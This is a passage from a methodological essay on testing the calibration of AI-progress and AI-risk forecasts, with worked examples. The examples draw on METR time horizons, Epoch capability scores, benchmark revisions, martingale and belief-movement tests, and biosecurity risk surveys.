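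### Grouping, block bootstraps and robust standard errors

An analyst who plans a single test on a fixed date can use more familiar methods to allow for dependence. The simplest is to group the questions, average the residuals in each group, and treat each average as one observation.

Questions are easier to group by the quarter of their scheduled deadline than by model release, because nobody knows in advance which release will settle a question, and a question that resolves no has no release to belong to. Neighbouring quarters can still be dependent, since a model released in late December may affect questions due in December and in March. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters on several separate periods and stress that the forecast dates must differ as well as the resolution dates. Otherwise the same election or model release could affect every group. With twelve-month horizons,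 this means the groups must be at least a year apart.

A block bootstrap keeps neighbouring results together. The analyst cuts the record into blocks of consecutive results, draws blocks at random with replacement to build thousands of artificial records, and measures how much the average residual varies across them. The blocks must be longer than the period over which errors are related, so five years of forecasts with a twelve-month horizon provide five blocks at most.

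Standard errors robust to autocorrelation, the correlation between results at different times, use a formula instead of resampling. Henzi and Ziegel used one with "Bartlett weights" for their rain forecasts. Its estimate of the variance of an average is

(1/n) × [γ₀ + 2 Σ (1 − k/(L + 1)) γₖ], summed over k from 1 to L

where γₖ measures how strongly results k steps apart vary together, and L is the largest gap the analyst allows for. They warn that the choice of variance estimator can dramatically affect whether such a test is valid.

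The formula also requires a meaningful order in time, which 30 questions with the same deadline do not have. A shock that affects all of them moves the average, so it does not show up in the deviations around the average. For 30 questions forecast at 30% with a correlation of 0.3, the standard error estimated from these deviations is about 0.07, but the true value is 0.26.

All three methods become unreliable when there are few independent groups. The table assumes a calibrated panel whose group averages are independent and follow a bell-shaped distribution.

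| Number of groups | False-positive rate at the usual cut-off of 1.96 standard errors | Cut-off that gives 5% | Chance that all groups err in the same direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19% | 4.30 | 25% |
| 5 | 12% | 2.78 | 6% |
| 10 | 8% | 2.26 | 0.2% |
| 20 | 6% | 2.09 | almost zero |

For grouped averages, the stricter cut-off restores the 5% rate, but with three groups the test will detect only a very large bias. The block bootstrap can't be fixed as simply. If the average error has the same sign in every block, it has that sign in every artificial record too, so the bootstrap always rejects calibration. This makes its false-positive rate at least 25% with three blocks and 6% with five. Robust standard errors are usually used with the 1.96 cut-off, which relies on large samples, and they also tend to be too small when there are few independent periods.

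Averaging e-values within groups and multiplying across them works better when there are few groups. The test stays valid if each group's forecasts come after the previous group's outcomes, and the analyst can check it repeatedly, but it has less power. In the running example, three groups can produce an e-value of at most (5/3)³ ≈ 4.6, and an alarm needs at least six groups. A programme with quarterly questions would therefore have to wait at least a year and a half for an alarm, which is reasonable given how little a few quarters can show. For an annual review on a fixed date, grouped averages with the stricter cut-off are a reasonable alternative once there are about ten groups.

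### Dependence between streams

A monitor with many streams also has to allow for dependence between them. The e-d-BH procedure, which limits false reports relative to monitoring time, does not require independent streams. But Dandapanthula and Ramdas require each stream's detector to stay valid when the decision to stop uses results from all the streams, as it does when people look at a whole dashboard before deciding what to do.

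The counterexample has two streams of random numbers, and the second always shows the number that the first will show next. Each stream looks normal on its own, but anyone who watches both can see the first stream's results in advance. Something similar could happen if a company's announcements settle the questions in one stream, and an independent leaderboard settles those in another by confirming the same scores a month later.

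Suppose the forecasts in the leaderboard stream are all 30% and are calibrated given that stream's own history. An observer who has seen the announcements keeps going while the next result will be a yes and stops just before the first no. For a plain e-process that starts at 1, the expected evidence on stopping is

0.7/(1 − 0.3 × 5/3) = 1.4

which is above the permitted limit of 1. The observer has not altered any result and has only chosen when to stop.

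Correlation between results that arrive at the same time does no such harm, because nobody can use one to predict another. The condition concerns only the expected payout of the next bet, given the past results of every stream. Dandapanthula and Ramdas simulated 100 streams with occasional extreme values and a correlation of 0.5 between them. Each bet paid 1.5 if the new observation was positive and 0.5 if it was negative. The false discovery rate of e-d-BH stayed low as 10 streams changed and then 10 more.

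Long horizons bring the problem back even when the questions within each stream do not overlap. Suppose a cybersecurity question is open from January to June, and a strong mathematics result in another stream in March makes a yes more likely. The bet on the cybersecurity question still has January's odds. The simplest safeguard is to ask the questions in all streams on the same date and let them all resolve before the next round begins. The analyst then averages the payouts within each stream and updates all the detectors together.

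This safeguard does not make it valid to multiply evidence across streams in the same round. If one release produces a payout of 5/3 in each of 40 streams, a pooled alarm that multiplies them will increase its evidence by a factor of about 750 million in a single round. The pooled alarm that adds the detector values remains valid because the validity of a sum, like that of an average, does not depend on how the streams are related.

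## When the world, the questions or the measurements change

AI systems improved faster in 2025 than in 2023, and the benchmarks that measure them have changed too. AI progress is therefore not stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour changes over time. This invalidates some monitoring methods but not others.

### Which methods need a stable world

A test of stated probabilities, such as betting against the forecaster, works in a changing world because a calibrated panel allows for the chance that conditions will change. Four other common methods do rely on stationarity:

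- Alarm thresholds learned from past errors treat the old size of error as normal.
- Sliding-window baselines do the same with the most recent errors.
- Extrapolated trends continue the old rate of progress.
- Corrections fitted to old results repeat the old relationship between forecasts and outcomes, even if the panel has since fixed its mistake.

Suppose a panel's forecasts of a benchmark score have a typical miss (one standard deviation) of 4 points. An analyst raises an alarm whenever a forecast misses by more than 8 points, which happens about 5% of the time. Progress then becomes harder to predict, so the panel doubles the width of its intervals, and its typical miss doubles to 8 points. Its PIT values are still evenly spread because the intervals have grown as much as the errors, but 32% of results now trigger the alarm.

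### Faster progress since 2024

The best-documented change of pace is in the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fits two joined straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025. Epoch AI tried 5,000 possible dates for the join and chose 8 April 2024, which gave the smallest squared error. Before that date, the index rose by 8.3 points a year, and afterwards it rose by 15.5 points a year.

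The speed-up is more certain than its date. When Epoch AI resampled the data, two lines fitted better than one in 80% to 90% of the resampled datasets, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised the extra parameters. 90% of the estimated dates fell between March 2023 and August 2024, and the ratio of the new pace to the old ranged from 1.3 to 3.1. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* also says that real accelerations might be more gradual than a single breakpoint suggests.

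Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a stricter method. It fits eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and compares how well they predict the rest. On three of four measures, the best predictor was two separate lines, one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all others. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, a single straight line did best. That benchmark allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, but it also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a change. The three measures that showed faster progress are concentrated in programming and mathematics. A panel that ignored the speed-up might therefore become miscalibrated on those subjects while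 its other forecasts stayed calibrated.

METR's time horizons show a similar change. A model's 50% horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three doubling times for this horizon, depending on which models the calculation includes. The last column of the table applies each doubling time to Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025 with an estimated horizon of 320 minutes.

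| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Best horizon a year after Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 92 hours |

The UK AI Security Institute has shortened its estimated doubling time for cyber tasks from 8 months to 4.7 months. That raises the expected growth over a year from 2.8 times to 5.9 times.

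There are few newer measurements. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that scores on its index rise by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. The website Globaia reports that METR published an assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 and estimated that progress at the company had about doubled. METR's figure for the benchmark trend was higher than Anthropic's, mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models.

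### How a fixed trend fails after a break

Suppose a forecaster in April 2024 started from GPT-4 Turbo's score of 127.25 on the Epoch index and assumed that the old pace of 8.3 points a year would continue. The table compares the resulting predictions with the scores in Epoch AI's first analysis.

| Model | Trend forecast | Actual score | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, December 2024 | 133.0 | 142.3 | 9.3 |
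| GPT-5, August 2025 | 138.3 | 150.0 | 11.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 140.7 | 154.0 | 13.3 |

The forecast would still have failed with a reasonable range of error. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the next non-reasoning model extends about 5 points on either side of its trend line. With intervals of that width, all three PIT values would be above 0.99, and an alarm would be justified.

Most of the error had already appeared by the time of o1, an early reasoning model, and it grew by only 4 points in the following eleven months. A forecaster who restarted the line from o1's score but kept the old pace would have predicted 150.0 for Gemini 3 Pro, which is 4 points too low instead of 13. Restarting from the latest score is enough after a one-off jump, but after a lasting change of pace the forecaster also has to re-estimate the pace, which takes several more results.

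### Start dates chosen after seeing the data

METR's table shows faster growth for later start dates. A real acceleration would produce this pattern, but an analyst who chooses the start date after seeing the results will find some acceleration even in a steady trend.

Suppose each half-year brings either half a doubling or one and a half, with equal probability, so the true average is one. An analyst looks back over the last three, four, five and six half-years and reports whichever period shows the fastest growth. The reported rate will average 1.11 doublings per half-year, which is 11% too high. One time in eight, the last three half-years will all have been fast, and the analyst will report a doubling time of four months instead of six. Anyone who extends that trend will overestimate progress, and a monitor may attribute the error to a change in the world, although it was in the forecast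 from the start.

When Epoch AI compares a one-line fit with a two-line fit, it counts the break date as one extra parameter. This only partly corrects for overfitting, because searching thousands of dates gives the two-line fit more freedom to match chance variation than an ordinary parameter would.

METR's 2024 start date has better support than a search of that kind would provide. According to *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, METR had already suggested in its original report that horizons might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024, though from only six data points. Models released afterwards therefore provided a partial test, and the fast pace held. The general rule is to name the start date first and judge it only on later results.

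### When the measurement changes

A forecast can also appear to go wrong because someone has changed how the outcome is measured. METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve that relates the model's success rate to task length. Until March 2026, its calculation included a penalty that made these curves too shallow. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that this raised the 50% horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones. Correcting the mistake reduced the estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

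Suppose a panel's median forecast for a new model was 15 hours and its 25th percentile was 12 hours. If the model's result is 15 hours under the old calculation and 12 under the new one, the correction moves the PIT value from 0.50 to 0.25. Several results like this would make a calibrated panel seem to have started overestimating AI. They could also hide the error of a panel that was underestimating it.

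When a model's time horizon is close to the length of the longest tasks, it depends heavily on how the curve is fitted and which tasks are included. METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results to count every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was now strictly better, because the fitted curve no longer had to account for a few failures on easy tasks. Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced the original 12 hours to about 7.

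New tasks moved some estimates even further. In January 2026, METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated 14 models. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. A forecaster who had given a 90% chance that GPT-5's horizon was below 200 minutes would have been right on the old tasks but wrong on the new ones. METR considers the new collection an improvement but thinks its tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, so the two versions measure slightly different things.

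Even an unchanged measurement contains noise. METR (2026) says its error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for recent models. If forecasters give well-calibrated 80% ranges for models' true time horizons, and measurement adds an independent error as large as their own uncertainty, only 64% of the published results will fall inside those ranges. If noise grows as models approach the limit of what the tasks can measure, this share will fall further and the forecasters will seem to become overconfident. Forecast questions should therefore specify the published figure, so that forecasters know to allow for measurement error.

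The Epoch index also changes, because Epoch AI recalculates every score when it adds data. Epoch AI added seven benchmarks to the index in the summer of 2026, according to its *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Gemini 3 Pro's score was 153.99 in Epoch AI's first analysis and 153.06 in the September 2026 edition. A one-point revision is small compared with the misses in the trend table, but it can matter when the gap is smaller. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's language models forecast 176 for March 2027, only about 3 points above Epoch AI's latest trend line extended to that date.

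The scale is partly a matter of convention. *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where equal steps in the score are not necessarily equal steps in ability. So a pace of 14 points a year is not necessarily more than twice as much real progress as a pace of 6. PIT values avoid this difficulty if the forecast and the outcome are on the same version of the scale. Stretching the upper end of the scale then moves both together, and the forecast probability below the outcome stays the same.

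### Ceilings and faulty questions

A benchmark stops providing useful outcomes once the best models reach its limit, which usually takes one to three years, according to Epoch AI. On 8 May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) records that the tracker's log showed no later update as of 6 October. All three forecasts in the table of doubling times are above 16 hours, so METR's current tasks cannot show which is right.

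If METR measures only the models it can measure well, the record will omit the strongest ones, and a panel that underestimates progress will look better than it is. An analyst can avoid this by recording "above 16 hours" as a range of PIT values, just as they would for any result beyond a forecast's upper bound.

On a benchmark scored from 0% to 100%, the ceiling also limits how far a forecast can fall below the actual score. A forecast of 60% can be up to 40 points too low, but a forecast of 95% can be at most 5 points too low. A panel's average error will therefore shrink as scores approach the top, even if the panel has learned nothing about the pace of progress.

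Faulty questions can put the highest achievable score on a benchmark well below 100%. The AI Digest survey's median forecast for SWE-bench Verified, 88%, was 7 points above the best score. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems explained the gap, since earlier analyses had put the error rate at 5% to 10%. A later OpenAI audit, described in The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, found that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it examined had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, and a model that failed only those would score 84%. Faults in the benchmark may therefore explain some of the respondents' apparent optimism.

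Correcting a benchmark can reverse the sign of a forecast's error. Suppose a model can solve 80% of the problems in a mathematics test, but a tenth of the answer keys are wrong. It scores 72%, and a forecast of 76% looks too high. Correcting the keys raises its score to 80%, and the same forecast looks too low. Epoch AI's corrected version of FrontierMath raises this problem for any forecast made before June 2026.

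Running only part of a benchmark also changes the quantity being measured. The survey's result for RE-Bench came from five of the benchmark's seven tasks. The highest possible score ranges from 1.25 on one task to 2.53 on another, so the average score depends on which tasks the evaluators include.

### When the mix of questions changes

Pooled calibration can change even when nothing changes within any category. The earlier panel gives every event a 30% chance, although half of the benchmark events and only a tenth of the computing events happen. The table shows what happens to this panel as the share of benchmark questions grows.

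| Year | Benchmark questions | Events | Computing questions | Events | All events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 20 (50%) | 40 | 4 (10%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| 2 | 60 | 30 (50%) | 20 | 2 (10%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| 3 | 70 | 35 (50%) | 10 | 1 (10%) | 36 of 80 (45%) |

The panel was equally wrong throughout, but a change in the mix of questions makes it look perfectly calibrated in year 1 and 15 points too low in year 3. Weighting each year's category rates by the year 1 mix removes this apparent drift, because the combined rate is then 30% every year (half of 50% plus half of 10%).

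A changing mix of questions can also hide real drift. If the benchmark rate rises to 60% while the share of benchmark questions falls to 40%, the pooled rate stays at 30% (0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10%).

The same arithmetic affects the quantities that panels forecast. Todd (2026) notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at 8 times a year in 2026. OpenAI had been growing at three to four times a year and Anthropic at ten, and Anthropic's share of the total was rising. If OpenAI had grown steadily by 3.5 times a year from its revenue of $5.5 billion at the end of 2024, and Anthropic by 10 times a year from $0.9 billion, their combined revenue would have grown 4.4 times in 2025 and 5.6 times in 2026. The change in mix alone explains most of the 2025 figure but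 not the 2026 rate. A forecast that extrapolated combined revenue at a constant rate would have been too low even if neither company's growth had sped up.

A move to shorter questions can have the same effect, so the analyst should compare only forecasts with the same horizon.

A panel's calibration can also drift because its membership changes. Suppose half the members typically say 20% and the other half 40% about events that happen 30% of the time, so the average forecast is right. If the members who say 20% leave, the average rises to 40% and the panel starts to overestimate, although no member has changed their mind. If the other half left instead, the panel would underestimate.

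### Keeping the comparison fixed

An analyst can rule out many of these explanations by preparing for them when the panel answers the questions. Each question should name the benchmark version and calculation method, and the analyst should save a copy of the data and code. "The 50% horizon on METR's Time Horizon 1.1 tasks, using the March 2026 calculation" is safer wording than "METR's horizon". The information shown to forecasters should also stay fixed during a survey round. In the AI Digest survey, the reference score for SWE-bench Verified changed several weeks after the survey opened, so respondents did not all see the same score.

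When a measurement changes, the analyst can score the old forecasts against both the old and new versions. The score on the version named in the question is the main result, because the panel was forecasting that version. Comparing it with the score on the new version shows how much the change matters. If a drift alarm appears on only one version, the change in measurement may have caused it.

If the old version is no longer available, the analyst needs models that someone has measured on both versions. METR made such measurements when it moved to new testing software. On the enlarged task collection, o3's horizon was 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with the new, so the change made little difference to that model. Changing the tasks raised one model's horizon by 55% and lowered another's by 57%, so multiplying every old forecast by the same number would be wrong. METR could not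 re-estimate some older models because they were no longer publicly available.

The best protection against changes in the panel and its questions is a fixed core, in which the same people answer the same kinds of question, with the same horizon, in every round. A question such as "Will the best score on this benchmark rise by at least 10 points in the next six months?" can be repeated until the benchmark nears its ceiling. The analyst calculates the core's calibration separately and compares it with that of the full panel. If only the full panel's calibration changes, turnover or the new questions are the likely cause. The core may be unrepresentative, because people who keep answering for years may be more careful than those who leave, and it will contain fewer results than the full record.

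### Testing for a forecast breakdown

A trend rule fitted to old data needs a different test from a panel's probabilities. Giacomini and Rossi (2009), in *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns*, define a breakdown as a significantly worse performance on new data than on the data used to fit the model. For each new result, the analyst calculates

surprise loss = loss on the new result − average loss on the fitted data

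The loss might be the squared error. If the model still works as well as before, surprise losses should average about zero. The test statistic is

√n × (average surprise loss) / σ̂

where n is the number of new results and σ̂ estimates the variability of the surprise losses, allowing for dependence between them. On a single date fixed in advance, a value above 1.645 is evidence of a breakdown at the 5% level.

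Suppose the trend's squared error in the earlier Epoch index example had averaged 9 on the old data. The three later misses have an average squared error of 133, so the average surprise loss is 124. Three misses that all follow from one change of pace are far too few to estimate σ̂, so even a loss this large is not decisive.

Lack of data is the main obstacle to applying the test to AI trends. The test relies on large samples both before and after the fitting date, and on dependence that fades with time. It also requires the expected loss to stay the same if there has been no breakdown, though some other features of the data can change. Fitting also makes a model look more accurate on its own data than it is on new data. For a straight line fitted to 17 evenly spaced points, the expected squared error on the next point is about 42% higher than the average on those 17, even if nothing changes.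 Giacomini and Rossi provide a correction for this overfitting, and an analyst with so few points would need it.

A forecast can break down without losing calibration. In the example of the panel that doubled its intervals, the average squared error rose from 16 to 64, which the breakdown test could well detect, but the stated probabilities remained right. An analyst can therefore apply the breakdown test to a trend rule and the calibration test to the panel, then compare the results. If the trend rule breaks down but the panel stays calibrated, the world has probably changed and the panel has allowed for it. If both fail, the world has probably changed and the panel has missed it, unless a new version of the benchmark caused both failures. If only the panel fails, the analyst should first check for changes in the panel's members or its questions.

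## Risk forecasts that resolve late or concern rare events

The tests described so far need outcomes, and the gravest AI risks produce hardly any. Suppose a panel puts the chance of some harm at 1% a year and the true rate is 3%. A sceptic who bets on 3% triples their money in a year when the harm occurs and keeps 0.97/0.99, or about 98%, of it in a year when it does not. On average, the logarithm of the evidence grows each year by

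0.03 ln 3 + 0.97 ln(0.97/0.99) ≈ 0.0132

Reaching 20 therefore takes about 228 independent question-years, where a question-year is one question open for one year. Asking more people about the same harm does not shorten the wait, because all their forecasts depend on the same outcome. Asking ten questions about ten different harms would cut the wait to about 23 years if the harms were independent, but one widely used AI model could cause several of them.

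| Stated probability | True rate | Questions needed to reach 20 | Events expected by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 19 | 6 |
| 1% | 3% | 228 | 7 |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | about 2,300 | 7 |

The last column hardly changes. The sceptic needs six or seven events to show that a risk is three times as high as forecast, however rare the events are. That is too many to wait for if the events are catastrophes.

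### What one catastrophe would show

In the 1%-against-3% example, neither one catastrophe in a decade nor none comes close to settling which rate is right. Exactly one catastrophe multiplies the odds in favor of the 3% rate by 2.5, and none multiplies them by 0.82. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would give the higher one a 71% chance after one catastrophe and a 45% chance after none.

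The p-value from an ordinary test is misleading if people single out the forecast because the catastrophe happened, just as it is for a category chosen for its misses. If the catastrophe happens in the first year, the p-value is 0.01, which in that case makes the evidence against the forecast seem stronger than it is.

A single event provides stronger evidence for one forecast over another when the two are far apart. If one source puts the probability of a catastrophe in the coming year at 0.01% and another puts it at 1%, a catastrophe that year would favour the second source by 100 to 1, while a year without one would favour the first by only 1.01 to 1.

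Years without the harm are weak evidence even against a forecast that is far too high. Suppose the harm is impossible, and we compare a forecast of 1% a year with a forecast of zero. Each year multiplies the likelihood ratio against the 1% forecast by 1/0.99, so the ratio takes 299 years to reach 20. Forecasts of human extinction have a further problem, because nobody would be left to record the extinction, so the record can contain only years without it, whatever the risk was.

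### Probabilities that move predictably

An analyst who cannot wait for outcomes can study how the forecasts change. A calibrated probability of a fixed event equals the average of its possible later values, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone who says 5% today, but sees an even chance that the next AI model will move them to 20%, should already say at least 10%. Statisticians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

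The philosopher Joe Carlsmith observes that when a model such as GPT-4 comes out, many people who had not been worried about AI risk become much more worried. He accepts that this makes sense if they had not expected AI to improve so much so soon. But if they did expect the improvement, they had no reason to wait for the release before raising their estimate of the risk.

The martingale property gives a simple test for rising forecasts. The test statistic is the current probability divided by the first one. If the forecasts are calibrated, this ratio has an expected value of 1 at every date, so it is an e-process. A calibrated probability that starts at 1% therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20%. If a panel's forecast does rise that far, the e-value against its calibration is 20, even before the question resolves.

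The test is much less useful for falling forecasts. If a panel lowers its probability from 1% to 0.1%, a sceptic who bet against the event gains less than 1%. A calibrated forecaster's probability should also usually decline slowly. For example, the probability of a catastrophe by 2050 should fall a little with each uneventful year, because these declines balance the small chance of a jump to 100%.

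Checking successive forecasts for drift requires the event to stay the same. The Forecasting Research Institute's automated dashboard gives probabilities of an AI catastrophe by 2030 and by 2050, which an analyst can follow from month to month. Its probability for the next twelve months covers a new period each time, so it could rise steadily without any error in the forecasts.

### Movement and uncertainty

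A forecaster can also change their mind too much without drifting in either direction. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, provide a test for this. Write πₜ for the probability at time t. They define

movement = Σ (πₜ₊₁ − πₜ)²

uncertainty = πₜ(1 − πₜ)

and prove that, for a forecaster who updates correctly, the expected movement between any two dates equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. Changes of mind should, on average, bring a matching gain in certainty.

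Their example is a person who watches two tosses of a fair coin and forecasts the chance of two heads.

| Tosses | Probability of two heads | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25% → 50% → 100% | 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 25% → 50% → 0% | 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |

The four movements average 3/16. This equals the initial uncertainty, 0.25 × 0.75, and no uncertainty remains at the end. Movement along a single path can be above or below the average, so the test applies to the average over many paths.

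A probability that starts at 10% has an uncertainty of 0.09, so by the equality its squared changes should sum to 0.09 on average by the time the question resolves. A forecaster who only ever moved by one percentage point would therefore make 900 changes on average, which is where the forum post *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* gets its title. A commenter objects that beliefs need not follow a random walk of this kind, and the equality does not require one. A single jump from 10% to 40% adds as much to the sum as all 900 small changes.

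Suppose a panel's probability of catastrophe by 2100 goes from 10% to 20% and back, then does the same again. Each of the four changes adds 0.01 to the movement, for a total of 0.04, while uncertainty has not fallen. This suggests overreaction but is far from proving it. Augenblick and Rabin show that, for a question that starts at 10%, movement above 1.64 is enough to reject correct updating at the 5% level, which would take more than 160 such changes. The true cut-off is probably lower, but they do not have a tight one.

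Pooling many questions gives a more powerful test, which checks whether movement minus uncertainty reduction averages zero. The test relies on a large-sample approximation, and Augenblick and Rabin advise using it only when total movement is at least 3. Twelve questions that start at 50% should produce that much movement by the time they resolve, but about 300 are needed if they start at 1%. For rare events, this test is therefore limited by nearly the same shortage of data as a test of outcomes.

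Augenblick and Rabin studied the probabilities that more than 3,000 forecasters gave for nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. These probabilities moved about 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty justified. Forecasters who revised a lot on one event tended to do so on others. In a large betting market for sports events, movement and uncertainty reduction were close to equal.

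The test has two limitations when applied to a risk panel. Random noise in the reported probabilities adds movement, so if a survey's respondents change from round to round, they will seem to overreact. A forecaster who ignores all news also passes the test, because someone who says 1% every year has no movement and no reduction in uncertainty. This satisfies the equality whether the real risk is 1% or 30%.

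### Why median arrival dates need different treatment

Forecasts of general AI often take the form of a median date, which does not have to behave like a martingale. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that general AI will arrive in 2030 and a 40% chance that it will arrive in 2060. The median is 2030. Next year some research result will reveal which date is right, so the median will either stay at 2030 or move to 2060. Its expected value next year is

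0.6 × 2030 + 0.4 × 2060 = 2042

The forecaster can expect their median to move twelve years later on average, and has made no mistake.

Median dates also move later because time passes without the event happening. Pruss (2023) discusses a puzzle by the philosopher Alan Hájek in which a cable engineer will come at some time between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m. If every moment is equally likely, the median is noon. If the engineer hasn't come by 10 a.m., the median is 1 p.m., and if the engineer still hasn't come by noon, it is 2 p.m. Anyone who looks only at mornings when the engineer hasn't come yet will see the median move later every time. Forecasts of when general AI will arrive are likewise all made in a case where the event hasn't happened yet, and this will remain true until it arrives.

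Mean dates have the martingale property, but they can't be tested on their own. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values can be very likely under some set of possible outcomes. A ten-year shift in the mean is large if the plausible dates span fifteen years but small if they span a thousand. The analyst also needs the forecaster's variance, because the expected squared movement of the mean equals the expected reduction in variance. For general AI, the mean may not exist, since some of the probability is on it never arriving.

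When a forecast gives a median arrival date, the analyst should track the probability of arrival by a fixed date. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that in February 2026 the Metaculus community gave general AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. If the median later moves to 2035, the analyst should look up the new probability of arrival by 2033. If it is 43%, the analyst records a movement of 0.07², or about 0.005, and leaves the two-year shift in the median out of the test.

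The same caution applies to the *AI 2027* forecasters. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, plots their median dates for a "superhuman coder". Three of these medians moved later during 2025, towards FutureSearch's own more conservative date, and two moved back earlier in the first quarter of 2026. To tell whether this reversal was an overreaction, we would need the probabilities the forecasters gave for one fixed year each time they updated.

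### Probabilities that have to fit together

A coherence check identifies forecasts that cannot all be right, and it can be run before any outcomes are known. For example, the probability of a catastrophe by 2050 can't be lower than the probability by 2030, and the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes can't add up to more than 100%.

Coherence checks should be applied to individuals' forecasts, because a group's medians can be incoherent even when every member's forecasts are coherent. Suppose three people each divide 100% among three mutually exclusive outcomes, and each gives 60% to a different outcome and 20% to each of the other two. The median for every outcome is 20%, so the medians add up to only 60%.

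Stated ranges can contradict one another in a similar way. In *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024), the security researcher Nicholas Carlini invited readers to answer about 30 questions. Half asked for a probability and half for a range that the reader was 90% sure would contain the answer. One of the range questions asked what share of the other participants the best AI system would beat in a well-known programming contest.

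Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, found that at most half of the respondents' ranges can contain the answer, whatever it turns out to be. The respondents chose narrow ranges at different points on the scale, although any of them could have answered "0 to 100%".

If every range had a 90% chance of containing the answer, 10% of them would miss on average, so the share that misses, divided by 10%, is an e-value. Here at least half the ranges must miss, which makes the e-value at least 5. One question can give at most 10, when every range misses. Carlini reports the same overconfidence on all his questions, but an analyst can't simply multiply their e-values, because many of the errors depend on the same AI progress. The contradiction is good evidence that the group was overconfident, but it isn't enough to trigger an alarm set at 20, and it doesn't show which half was wrong.

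Carlini wrote in February 2025 that it was too early to grade the answers, which concern 2027 and 2030. He had offered to email participants every January from 2026 to 2030 with the results of their predictions so far. No public grading seems to have appeared, and the deadline for the 2027 questions has not passed.

### Lesser incidents and capability thresholds

A third approach is to test forecasts of events that should come before a catastrophe. Suppose a panel expects five serious incidents with AI systems a year and one catastrophe for every 500 incidents, which implies about a 1% chance of catastrophe a year. If 15 incidents happen in the first year, the panel has clearly underestimated their frequency, since 15 or more would happen in only about 0.02% of years if the expected rate were right and incidents were independent. But the count doesn't test the estimate of one catastrophe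 per 500 incidents. Better reporting could also have raised the count without any increase in danger.

The best worked example is a 2025 study described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. In it, 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the annual risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. They then estimated it again under various assumptions about what language models could do by early 2026 and what safeguards were in place.

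| Assumption | Median expert's annual risk |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of experts on a virology troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with protection against misuse of the models and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

Distinguishing the first two figures by counting epidemics would take too long to be useful. If the panel forecast an annual risk of 0.3% and the true rate were 1.5%, the likelihood ratio against the forecast would take about 245 years to reach 20.

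The virology condition could be checked immediately. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it already matched the top team by April 2025. Most participants had not expected this until after 2030. The median forecast was several years too late, but this is one result, and a median date alone does not show how unlikely participants considered a match in 2025.

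The two risk figures also allow a coherence check. A single forecaster who gives a risk of 0.3% overall and 1.5% if the condition holds can give the condition at most a 20% chance, because 0.2 × 1.5% already accounts for the whole 0.3%. That forecaster should raise the overall figure to 1.5% after learning only that the condition held.

A later survey found no sign of such a rise. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about a human-caused outbreak in 2028 (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). Their median forecast was again 0.3%, under a broader definition that also counted $1 trillion in damage. The two surveys used different samples, and some respondents may not have known of o3's result. People may also overstate in advance how much a test score will change their minds. Asking the original participants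 again would help distinguish these explanations.

### A laboratory trial with the opposite error

That second survey was mainly meant to forecast a randomised trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. For eight weeks, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use language models from the summer of 2025.

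| Completed all three core tasks | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 12% | 6.6% |
| Internet and language models | 27% | 5.2% |

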